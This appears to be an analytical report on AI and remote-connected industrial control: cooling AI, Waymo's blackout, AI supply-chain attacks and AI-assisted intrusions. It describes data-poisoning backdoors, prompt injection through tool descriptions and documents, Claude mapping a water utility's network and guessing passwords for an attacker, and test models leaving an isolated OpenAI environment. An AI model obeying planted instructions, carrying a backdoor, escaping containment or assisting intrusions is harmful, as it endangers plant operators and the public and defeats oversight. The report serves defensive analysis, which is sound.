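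Limiting what a remote command can do therefore makes more sense than banning the connection. A manufacturer could receive readings from every inverter without being able to switch them all off. SolarPower Europe recommends putting the functions that control an inverter's output in a protected area of its hardware, where even a malicious update could not alter them. It also suggests sending commands through regulated intermediaries.

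A mandatory random delay would also help. If each inverter waited a random time of up to ten minutes before acting on a command to switch off, a loss of 3 GW would happen at about 5 MW per second, and the grid's reserves could keep up. The delay would have to be in the protected hardware, or an attacker could remove it with an update. Grid operators would need an exception for emergencies, which they would have to secure very carefully.

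### AI on the same platforms

There is little public evidence that inverter makers use forecasting models or AI optimisers to control their fleets, although a vendor's cloud is an obvious place to run AI because it already collects readings from every site and can send commands back. DNV sells software that optimises and controls solar and storage plants and works with its cloud monitoring platform, but such software does not necessarily use a learned model. The weaknesses reported in the two solar studies are in logins, permissions and updates, and an attacker could exploit them whether or not the servers were running AI.

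The attackers also tried to destroy files at a manufacturing company on the same day as the other attacks. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote part of the program the attackers used there. That part was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only about two-thirds of each file, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file.

An AI optimiser that controls a fleet could cause a sudden change in power without any intruder. Suppose one service manages 300,000 home batteries and predicts that electricity will become very cheap at 2 p.m. If it switches every battery at that moment from supplying 5 kW to drawing 5 kW, other sources have to supply another 3 GW at once.

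## AI control that depends on a remote service: Google's cooling plants and Waymo's cars

By August 2018, an AI system in Google's cloud was adjusting the cooling equipment in several of the company's data centres every five minutes. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs its driving software on board its cars, but the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm a decision. If the remote service fails, a data centre can return to its old cooling rules, but a taxi may be stopped in the middle of a junction.

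### From advice to direct control

The servers in a data centre turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Pumps, cooling towers and chillers (machines that cool water) remove this heat. Many combinations of settings will keep the servers cool, but some use much more energy than others.

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data centre cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that operators checked and carried out each recommendation themselves. The operators learned some useful habits from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they found that working this way took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand.

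The 2018 system made the changes itself, in a cycle that it repeated every five minutes:

1. The cloud system collected a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre.
2. Neural networks in the cloud predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discarded combinations that broke safety limits or whose predicted results were too uncertain, then chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
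4. It sent those settings back to the data centre.
5. The local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them.

Only the fourth step needs a connection into the plant. An advice-only service could receive readings through a one-way gateway and show its recommendations on an office screen, and an operator could enter the new settings by hand. Direct control from the cloud cannot work this way because the commands have to travel back into the plant.

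Without a return path, an operator has to enter the recommended settings by hand, which can be a lot of work. A five-minute cycle runs 288 times a day, so if each cycle changed 12 settings, the operator would have to enter 3,456 values daily. An advice service could update its recommendations less often, or include only the changes that save the most, but it would lose some of the savings.

A third option is to run the model inside the plant, so its commands never cross the boundary. The plant could keep its air gap, although staff would have to bring in new model weights by hand. Whether the plant needs an outside connection therefore depends on where the model runs, and a remote service using ordinary code would need one too.

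### What the safeguards can catch

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Before a command takes effect, the system rejects actions when its confidence is low, and both the cloud and the local control system check the chosen settings. During operation, the AI system stays in constant contact with the plant, and continuous monitoring checks for breaches of the safety limits. After a breach, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. The plant's older automatic rules remain available as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

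The local check is the most important safeguard on the return path because it still works if the cloud system is faulty or an intruder controls it. Suppose the local limits allow chilled water between 6°C and 12°C. The check would reject a command to set it to 20°C, but it would accept a command to switch between 6°C and 12°C every five minutes unless the local system also limited how quickly settings could change. If engineers copied a wrong temperature limit into the lists for both checks, a dangerous command could pass both.

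Google kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, which reduced the possible savings. Even so, savings grew from 12 per cent when direct control began to about 30 per cent nine months later. Google measured them against the data centres' past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of them.

### Two buildings on alternate days

DeepMind and Google later ran a better-controlled test with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains software by recording the results of its actions and favouring those that score well, and in these trials a lower energy bill meant a better score.

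The software used 50 measurements and chose 12 settings. In each cycle it generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that met 59 limits on the settings themselves. It then predicted the results of each combination and discarded any that seemed likely to break one of 24 further limits on readings such as water temperature.

To judge how uncertain a prediction was, the developers trained several neural networks on the same data. Each network started with different random weights and received the data in a different order. If their predictions for an action differed widely, the software treated that action as riskier. An action passed only if

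average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit,

where α sets how cautious the software is. Suppose the water must stay at or below 10°C and α is 1. An action with an average prediction of 9.5°C and a spread of 0.2°C scores 9.7°C and passes. Another with an average of 9.3°C and a spread of 0.9°C scores 10.2°C and fails, although its average prediction is cooler.

This method works less well when all the networks have learned the same mistake, and the training data made one such mistake likely. The building's old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings had hardly changed in its records. The networks could predict energy use in those records accurately even if their predictions barely depended on the settings, which made them useless for choosing new ones. An ordinary accuracy score would have missed this problem. The developers found it by changing one setting at a time,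 such as moving a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. It kept readings within their limits about as often as Trane's controller did, though neither did so all the time.

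These savings are more convincing than Google's 30 per cent because the trials compared the AI with the old controller on alternate days. They might be larger in an ordinary building, since engineers had tuned the old controller before the trials. They might be smaller over a full year, since the trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the AI saved less when the weather was hot and the chillers were close to full capacity.

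The local system had final control here too. It could change or reject the AI's settings, or switch back to its own rules. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the AI also handed control back whenever it found no safe action. This could happen because building managers sometimes specified limits that no combination of settings could satisfy.

Both buildings used the same algorithm, but each trained it on data from its own plant. A programming error could therefore affect both, while faulty behavior learned from one building's bad sensor would probably stay in that building. If a supplier trained a single model for all its customers, one customer's bad sensor could affect the others.

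### What is still running

It is hard to tell how much of this is in use today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) calls Google's cooling AI the industry's most visible deployment, but the article relies on a 40 per cent saving from Google's 2016 work, when operators still carried out the AI's recommendations, so it is weak evidence of what Google's data centres do now.

The building trials are no better as evidence of current use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts them as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a first-hand public source. Google might instead have used predictive control, in which software predicts the results of possible actions and picks the best. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, so the survey's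 doubt seems a little excessive. Either method needs a way to send commands back, so the choice between them doesn't affect the connection.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns. But the software sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that the car's choice is the safest one. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars on the road.

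The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The outage also caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog and delayed replies. According to InsideEVs, staff had to review each request and tell the car what to do, and the cars stood still while waiting.

Waymo says the number of failed traffic lights was the main cause of the city's gridlock, but accepts that its delayed responses added to the congestion in some places. It does not say how many requests the cars sent, how many staff were on duty or how long the cars waited, so nobody outside the company can check how much the delays contributed.

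Pictures from the day also showed stopped robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may need to free particular cars first to clear such a jam. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats every car as a separate case. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they could end up helping a car that is still blocked by others.

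As the blackout continued, city officials asked residents to stay off the roads. Waymo paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in groups.

Waymo's cars connect to the company by design, so the power cut did not cross an air gap. The cars' driving software kept running on board, but the power cut affected the fleet because a shared service staffed by people received too many requests at once.

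### Why the queue grew so quickly

A made-up example shows how a team that normally has plenty of spare capacity can fall hours behind. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 3 per cent chance of sending a request in any hour, for an average of 30 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, the number will usually be between about 20 and 40. A team that can clear 60 an hour would almost never have a backlog.

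Now suppose a power cut causes 300 requests in one hour. The team clears 60 of them, so 240 are still waiting when the hour ends. At 60 an hour, the last of those cars waits four hours:

(300 − 60) / 60 = 4 hours.

That assumes no new requests arrive. If requests keep arriving at the usual 30 an hour, the team reduces the backlog by only 30 an hour and needs eight hours to clear it. Stopped cars that block other cars could add more requests.

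The team's capacity looked generous only because its planners assumed the cars would need help at different times. That assumption is the same error as multiplying two plants' failure rates together when both depend on one supplier. The power cut was a common cause that increased many cars' need for help in the same hour.

Doubling the team would cut the longest wait from four hours to an hour and a half, since 180 requests would remain after the first hour and the larger team could clear 120 an hour. Preventing a backlog would take five times the usual staff. Cutting requests to a fifth would also prevent one, and the company would not have to pay people to sit idle on ordinary days.

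Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It announced a fleet-wide software update that would give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. It also said it would revise its emergency procedures and continue to train first responders to deal with its cars.

With fewer confirmation checks after the update, staff have fewer chances to notice something the software might have missed, which was the purpose of the checks. If the updated software misjudged a certain kind of dark junction, every car with the update could make the same mistake. Those 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can handle dark junctions, but it is not known how many of them staff had confirmed.

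### What each design does without its remote service

| Design | Path for commands from outside | What continues if the service fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-only analytics | None; a person makes the changes | The plant runs on its current settings | No new advice |
| Google's cooling system, 2018 | From the cloud to the local control system | On-site rules can run the cooling | Higher energy use |
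| Waymo's cars, December 2025 | From remote staff to the car | Driving software on board | Cars that need an answer may block the road |

Gamble and Gao list constant communication as a safeguard and the on-site rules as the backup. This suggests that a data centre would switch to those rules if the cloud stopped responding, although they do not describe a lost connection separately. Similarly, each of the Enercon turbines that lost their satellite link in 2022 could regulate itself.

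Waymo's problem was harder because the cooling system could fall back on its older rules, a complete controller that had run the plant for years. A Waymo car requests confirmation of a decision its on-board software has already reached, so falling back on that software means proceeding without confirmation. Waiting is the cautious choice for one car on a quiet street, but it is much less safe when dozens of cars are waiting at once and an ambulance has to get past them.

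A time limit on waiting for an answer could help. After two minutes without one, a car might pull over if it had room, or cross very slowly if it did not. Engineers would need to test that behaviour with many cars at the same junction, since a rule that works for one car could send ten to the same parking space.

A slow service can also be harder to handle than one that has failed completely, because software can detect a lost connection and switch to its fallback. In San Francisco, answers were still arriving, but late, and a car's software had no obvious way to predict whether the wait would be ten seconds or an hour. A cooling plant could have the same problem if it received settings based on hour-old readings. A local check on the age of each command would catch that.

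### How often AI controls industrial equipment

Surveys show that many industrial companies use AI, but reveal little about how often it controls equipment. Cisco, which sells industrial networking equipment, surveyed 1,000 operational leaders in 19 countries for its *2026 State of Industrial AI Report*. Two thirds of the organisations had moved to active use of AI, according to *Industrial AI Moves Into Physical Operations, Readiness Gaps Determine Scale* (2026), a summary for automation engineers. Active use could mean a camera that checks finished products for scratches but isn't connected to any motor or valve.

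The security company Claroty (2026) reports a similar figure in a press release. In a survey Sapio Research carried out for Claroty, 70 per cent of 2,000 business and technology managers said their organisations used AI in operational environments. This does not show that the AI could change a setting, and some of the managers, who included company founders and vice-presidents, may not have known how their organisations used AI.

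A third survey, run by Takepoint Research, asked about AI for OT security, such as software that looks for unusual network traffic. Its sponsors included two companies that sell OT security products. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 5.0 per cent of respondents regularly used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) for security. It also reports that 11.9 per cent had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. The rest may have had no such AI, or may not have checked. The announcement does not give the number of respondents.

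A better measure would be how many plants let a remote AI system change their settings. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, announced the webcast *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), sponsored by the security company OPSWAT, and promised it would include survey data on the risks of cloud-connected AI with this kind of access. The announcement gives no figures.

Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that early adopters are already moving AI into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents for batteries, solar farms and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for such sites. The claim is plausible, but Lee gives no numbers, so it is unclear how many companies it describes.

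### Whether the fallback would work

Lee also asks what would happen if an AI supplier went out of business overnight. A plant would need its fallback for months rather than the few minutes it takes to restore a connection. Under government guidance, operators should keep such a fallback, but many do not know how long theirs would last.

SANS asked 696 practitioners whether they could keep critical processes running safely by hand for more than 48 hours without their central control system. Only 15 per cent said they could, 34 per cent said they were partly capable, and 40 per cent did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure*). Security leaders in a smaller sample were far more confident, and all of them expected their plants to keep running if intruders compromised the whole office network. Only 58 per cent of the leaders' practice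 exercises required plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to do the work.

Losing the central control system is much more disruptive than losing an optimiser. Google's data centres could fall back on automatic rules without anyone turning valves by hand. But automatic rules also need maintenance. In the building trials the old controller ran every second day, so engineers would soon have noticed if it had stopped working. If a plant used AI control continuously for three years, its operators might discover only during an outage that nobody had updated the old rules for a new chiller. Running on the fallback for one day a month would reveal the problem sooner, but the plant would lose that day's energy savings.

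Staffing could make the problem worse. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* that a third of the organisations in the SANS survey were using AI or automation tools to cover possible staff shortages. The most common investment was in detecting threats and anomalies, which does not replace plant operators. If companies also use AI to replace experienced operators, fewer people will be able to run the plant when the AI is unavailable.

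## The AI software brought inside: code packages, model files and documents

A plant can run its AI on its own computers, with no internet connection, instead of relying on a remote service. The AI then keeps working during an outage at the supplier, and the supplier cannot change the model without the plant's knowledge. As an example of such a change, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months. Customers could not go back to the earlier model. A plant with its own copy of the weights can keep using the same model for as long as it likes.

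But staff still have to bring in the model and all the software it needs, and other plants use copies of the same files.

### What has to come in

Suppose a water company wants an assistant that answers technicians' questions about its pumps. It buys a server, keeps it off every outside network and imports five kinds of material.

| Import | Purpose | What plants with the same copy share |
|---|---|---|
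| Code packages | Load the model and pass it questions | Bugs, and any malicious code added before download |
| Containers | Bundle programs with the system software they need | Every package in the bundle |
| Model weights | Determine the answers | Blind spots and hidden behaviours |
| Connectors | Let the model read plant data, such as the historian | Coding flaws and misleading tool descriptions |
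| Documents | Give the assistant manuals and procedures to search | Errors and hidden instructions |

To measure how much code an AI system can depend on, Cesarano and Monperrus chose 48 open-source projects that companies are known to use. The projects depend directly on 4,664 packages, and those packages depend on others, which brings the total to 11,508. The whole collection contains about 392 million lines of code. The 48 projects account for 82.6 million of those lines, and the rest, nearly four times as much, comes from packages that an operator who chose the projects did not choose.

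The water company would need only part of this, because the 48 projects include software for collecting data and training models. The count also leaves out some software the company would need, such as drivers for graphics chips. The figures are only a rough guide to scale, but they show why nobody at the company could read all the code before installing it.

Model files can also contain code. A common file format called Pickle can run a program when somebody loads the model, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape when Developing* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and a year later they were still finding models that used the same trick. Many AI libraries have a safe loading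 mode that blocks it, but staff need to check that the mode is on.

Many connectors follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol, under which each connector gives the model a written description of its tools. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model treats this description as trustworthy, so a malicious one can steer the model's behaviour. An ordinary code scanner may miss the attack because it is written in plain English.

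The assistant searches the company's documents when a technician asks a question, rather than learning them during training. To make the documents searchable, a program splits them into passages, and a small second model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The small model converts the technician's question in the same way, and the program gives the main model the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. If staff update the small model but keep the old numbers for the passages, the search returns less relevant passages without an error message.

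Even before AI, two plants with the same pump had the same manual, and an error in it could mislead technicians at both. A language model adds the risk that it will follow instructions hidden in a document. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity company whose assistant uses a tampered source and recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, which an operator short of time might accept.

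### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use models from many providers through one interface. Developers normally install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry, about 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52 UTC. Both searched for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to internet addresses that did not belong to the project, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

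The company believes the attackers got in through a compromised vulnerability scanner called Trivy. The system that tests and publishes LiteLLM ran Trivy without fixing which version to use. The scanner could read the passwords for publishing new releases because every step of the process shared one environment. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer describe these mistakes. The attackers seem to have uploaded their versions straight to PyPI and left LiteLLM's public source code untouched.

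Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an AI company's analysis of download records, gives 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is probably the best figure because PyPI blocked the versions itself. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, while FutureSearch counted 46,996 in its 46-minute period.

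The number of victims could be much lower than the number of downloads, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day. Many victims may never have heard of LiteLLM, because other packages install it as a dependency. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and 88 per cent of them would have accepted a malicious version.

### An offline plant that copied packages that day

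A technician at an isolated plant who downloaded AI packages on an office computer that Tuesday and carried them in on a drive could have brought in a malicious version, depending on when and how the technician copied them.

The versions were available for 152 minutes. If the technician copied packages at a random moment in an eight-hour working day that included that whole period, the chance of copying them while those versions were available was 152/480, or about 32 per cent. A plant that copies packages once a month, at a random time, has about a 0.35 per cent chance of hitting a window of that length. A connected system that rebuilt its software every hour would certainly have done so during the 152 minutes.

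Even then, a lock file made before the attack would have protected the technician. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package to install, so the installer would have fetched an older, clean version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations had no such restriction and took the newest version. LiteLLM's official container was also safe because the company had fixed its package versions, but a container that the plant's staff built that day might not have been safe.

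If the technician first installed the packages on the office computer to check that they worked, the malware in version 1.82.8 would have run there immediately. It could then have sent out any credentials on that computer, perhaps including logins for suppliers' remote-access services. Downloading the finished package files without installing them would not normally have run the malware.

Inside the plant, version 1.82.8 would have run as soon as somebody installed it, while version 1.82.7 would have run only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Either version could have collected the passwords on the AI server but could not have sent them to the attackers, because the server had no route to the internet. LiteLLM and FutureSearch describe no other way to send the stolen data out.

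The air gap would not have protected the server itself. A bug in version 1.82.8 made the malware start copies of itself, which started more copies, until the computer was overloaded. FutureSearch thinks this bug exposed the malware. In an isolated plant, the bug might have done the most damage, since anything that relied on the AI server would have needed a local fallback. The malware also tried to spread to other servers in the same cluster, which doesn't require an internet connection.

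The plant could also have kept the malware longer than a connected company would. PyPI blocked downloads of the malicious versions, but a copy on the plant's own package server would have stayed there until somebody deleted it.

A company may set up an internal package server so that isolated machines can install software without going online. If connected machines use the same server, it links the two groups. In July 2026, AI models under test left an isolated OpenAI environment through a shared internal software service.

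### The experiment with 250 documents

An analyst can read malicious code, but nobody can tell what a model will do just by looking at its weights. Developers pretrain language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker could publish documents there to give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many documents this would take. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document started with ordinary writing, followed by the trigger and then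 several hundred random fragments of words. Including variations and repeats, they trained 72 models.

The researchers tried to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it succeeded on models of every size, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training.

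The 250 documents worked about equally well in the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that share would have been 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000, roughly 600 times fewer.

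The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, but more training on clean text gradually weakened it. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The largest AI models have far more than 13 billion weights, although a plant with a single server might well run a model with about 13 billion.

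### What later studies add

Later studies have extended this work to other behaviours and later stages of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion weights, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. The backdoor, which made an agent carry out a harmful action, survived the clean training and was stronger in larger models, but it was much weaker with only 2,500 poisoned documents. Since 250 documents were enough to produce gibberish, a more complicated attack probably needs far more than that.

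*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite effect of model size. Its poisoned text was meant to make a model prefer one answer over another. After being trained to follow instructions, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 per cent. The two studies planted different behaviours in different ways, so both results could be right. Neither provides much evidence about models a hundred times larger.

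Suppliers often train a general model further to adapt it to their own products, but they can't assume that this removes any backdoor the model already had. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), further training almost completely removed simple backdoors from some small models, while a backdoor designed to last survived almost intact.

A backdoor also needs a trigger. An attacker cannot type the trigger into an offline assistant, but could put it in a manual or supplier's bulletin that staff later import. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary text can also act as a trigger, so it might appear in the plant's own text without the attacker putting it there.

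### One base model behind several suppliers

Pretraining is so expensive that only a few organisations do it. Other companies usually build on one of these organisations' models, called a base model. Cesarano and Monperrus describe several ways to do this. One supplier might continue training the base model on pump manuals, another might train a smaller model to imitate the base model's answers, and a third might blend the base model's weights with those of a related model. A water company that bought from all three would have three differently named products under three contracts, all derived from the same base model.

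The shared fault can also be accidental. If the base model tends to confuse US gallons with imperial gallons, which are 20 per cent larger, all three products might make the same mistake, although the suppliers' own training could correct it in some of them.

This matters most when a plant uses one assistant to check another. Suppose each gives a wrong answer to 2 per cent of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of questions, or 4 in 10,000. If half of each assistant's errors come from the shared base model, β is 0.5 and the beta-factor formula gives

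(0.5 × 0.02) + (0.5 × 0.02)² = 0.0101.

Both would then be wrong on about 1 question in 100, roughly 25 times as often. Buying from different suppliers would have protected the plant much less than expected.

The same calculation applies across plants, although the errors may come years apart, as with the shared fault detector that missed one kind of bearing failure. An event that prompts staff at many sites to ask the assistant the same question, such as a supplier's recall notice, would make the errors happen at about the same time. The harm would depend on whether the assistant could only give advice or could also change settings.

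### What each check can detect

An inventory lists the packages, models and data that a product contains. On 24 March, a company with a complete inventory could have searched it for LiteLLM and found every affected machine, including those where another package had installed it as a dependency. An inventory could also show that three assistants share a base model. But somebody has to discover a problem before the company can use the inventory to trace it.

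Inventories of AI components are also hard to complete. Suppliers have commercial and legal reasons to keep the origins of their models secret. In 2023, when researchers found illegal images in a dataset used to train many image generators, no software could list all the models trained on it. Yang and colleagues also note that some AI projects use build numbers or a "latest" label that moves to each new release, which can make it hard for tools to identify affected versions.

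As with the Havex installers, a signature can show that a file came from its supplier. FutureSearch found that neither malicious version of LiteLLM matched a release in the project's public source code, so a signed record linking each package to its source would probably have exposed them. But the company had kept its publishing passwords where the scanner could read them, and the attackers could also have stolen a signing key kept there. LiteLLM has since started signing its containers and planned to replace the permanent passwords with short-lived ones.

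A developer who did not know that a model was poisoned would sign its weights in good faith. For some ordinary software, an independent party can rebuild the program from its source code and compare the hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that this doesn't work for a trained model, because training it twice on the same data produces different weights. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which ten industry practitioners said that companies often rely on contracts and their own checks when they choose a model.

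Quarantine means holding new files for a while before using them. PyPI suggests refusing packages less than three days old, except for urgent security fixes. That would have been long enough to avoid the compromised LiteLLM package, since the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. But waiting works only if somebody else installs the package and notices a problem, and a bug in the LiteLLM malware made it easier to notice. A poisoned model might show no sign of trouble for years.

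During the waiting period, staff can install the software on a test machine that blocks and records every outgoing connection. The malicious LiteLLM versions would have tried to contact an unfamiliar internet address, which a library on an isolated machine should not need to do. Some practitioners at the summit similarly cut off network access when building software, once the required packages had arrived. They considered this more reliable than package reputation scores.

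Of these checks, only behavioural tests examine what a model does. They can find common faults, such as the confusion over gallons, if the testers think to test for them. Backdoors are much harder to find because the tests would have to include the trigger. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests.

Specialised audits do better, but still miss many poisoned models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested an audit that was given the task to examine, and it detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models across three runs. It was better at finding strong backdoors, detecting 45 to 49 of the 53 models in which the attack worked at least 60 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

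That false alarm rate would be a serious problem if poisoned models were rare. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, auditing all 1,000 would give a little under a 60 per cent chance of finding it, and would also flag about 33 clean models. The test included only 30 clean models, too few to measure the rate precisely, but a plant would clearly need more evidence before rejecting a model. A plant should also test the exact version it plans to run. Companies often compress a model to fit a smaller computer, and Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression itself activated harmful behaviour.

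Because clean training data is hard to guarantee, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, which can work whatever the trigger is. At the water company, a connector could let the assistant read the historian but not write set points. A poisoned model could still give a technician bad advice, but it could not start a pump through that connector.

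## AI tools that find the links: a Mexican water utility and laboratory tests

Intruders can use AI against a water company that has never installed any. An intruder in the office network has to work out which of several hundred machines matter, and a link to the control network may look like an ordinary login page. A language model can read that page, look up the product and explain what it does. AI could therefore make existing links easier to find without creating new ones.

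### The gateway in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into 11 Mexican government organisations and the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered much of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, mostly AI-written scripts.

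The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to help plan the intrusion and to write and run most of the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the collected data and write it up in Spanish. One of Claude's scripts was 17,000 lines long and used only publicly known techniques. Claude kept revising it as parts failed.

In January, after getting into the utility's office network, the attacker asked Claude to survey it and gather information. The request did not mention industrial systems. Claude found, among other machines, a server running a vNode gateway, a product that passes plant data to the business network and offers monitoring and control through a web page. Claude identified the server as a possible route to the control systems and rated it an important target.

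The web page required a single password. Claude read suppliers' documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. The attacker then went back to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control equipment or seen any of the plant's operations.

The gateway was there to join the two networks, so the attacker had no air gap to cross. An engineer who had worked with such products would have recognised it at once. Dragos says that mapping a network by hand usually takes considerably longer than the few hours Claude needed, but gives no figure for manual mapping.

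This attacker, however, showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, which is the more important part of the case. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the page that introduces the full report, points out that far more intruders specialise in office networks than in control systems. Some of these office-network specialists can use a model to learn what a gateway is, and then turn to targets they would otherwise have overlooked.

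Dragos also concludes that firewalls, passwords and other preventive measures will become less effective as models improve, so operators need to monitor their control networks as well. Dragos sells such monitoring. In Monterrey, as far as anyone knows, a password that Claude couldn't guess was enough protection. Dragos also played down the more alarming claims about AI, saying that it had not seen AI carry out attacks on industrial systems by itself and that current models add no new techniques against them.

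### Eight goals in a Virginia laboratory

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and government contractor, tested how far AI models could get if no password stopped them at the gateway. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the tests, which took place in a laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The network there imitated a factory's, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Booz Allen arranged them in layered zones, as a working factory would.

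The company gave frontier models eight objectives, and they achieved all eight. Its staff told them which ranges of network addresses to look at, but supplied no engineering documents, program code or advice about industrial equipment. The models needed a person's approval before doing anything physical. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

In the best-known result, a run went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes the starting point as a compromise of the perimeter, so an intruder who still had to get in from the internet might need much longer.

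Sixteen minutes is very little time for a defender. If the intrusion set off an alert immediately and staff reviewed alerts once an hour, the chance of a review within those 16 minutes would be 16/60, or about 27 per cent. Staff would still have to understand the alert and act on it in the time left.

Two of the models' discoveries are especially relevant to forgotten links. One was a protective relay, a device that trips a breaker when it detects an electrical fault. Every second, the relay tried to connect to a partner device over the network but got no reply. A model detected these attempts, classed the relay as safety-critical and inferred that an intruder might be able to pose as the missing partner. The plant's network diagram could easily omit a leftover setting like this.

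The other was a SCADA gateway that was already logged in to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. The gateway let operators send commands to all 14, and an intruder who took it over could do the same. Stronger passwords on the controllers would not have helped much, because the gateway was already logged in.

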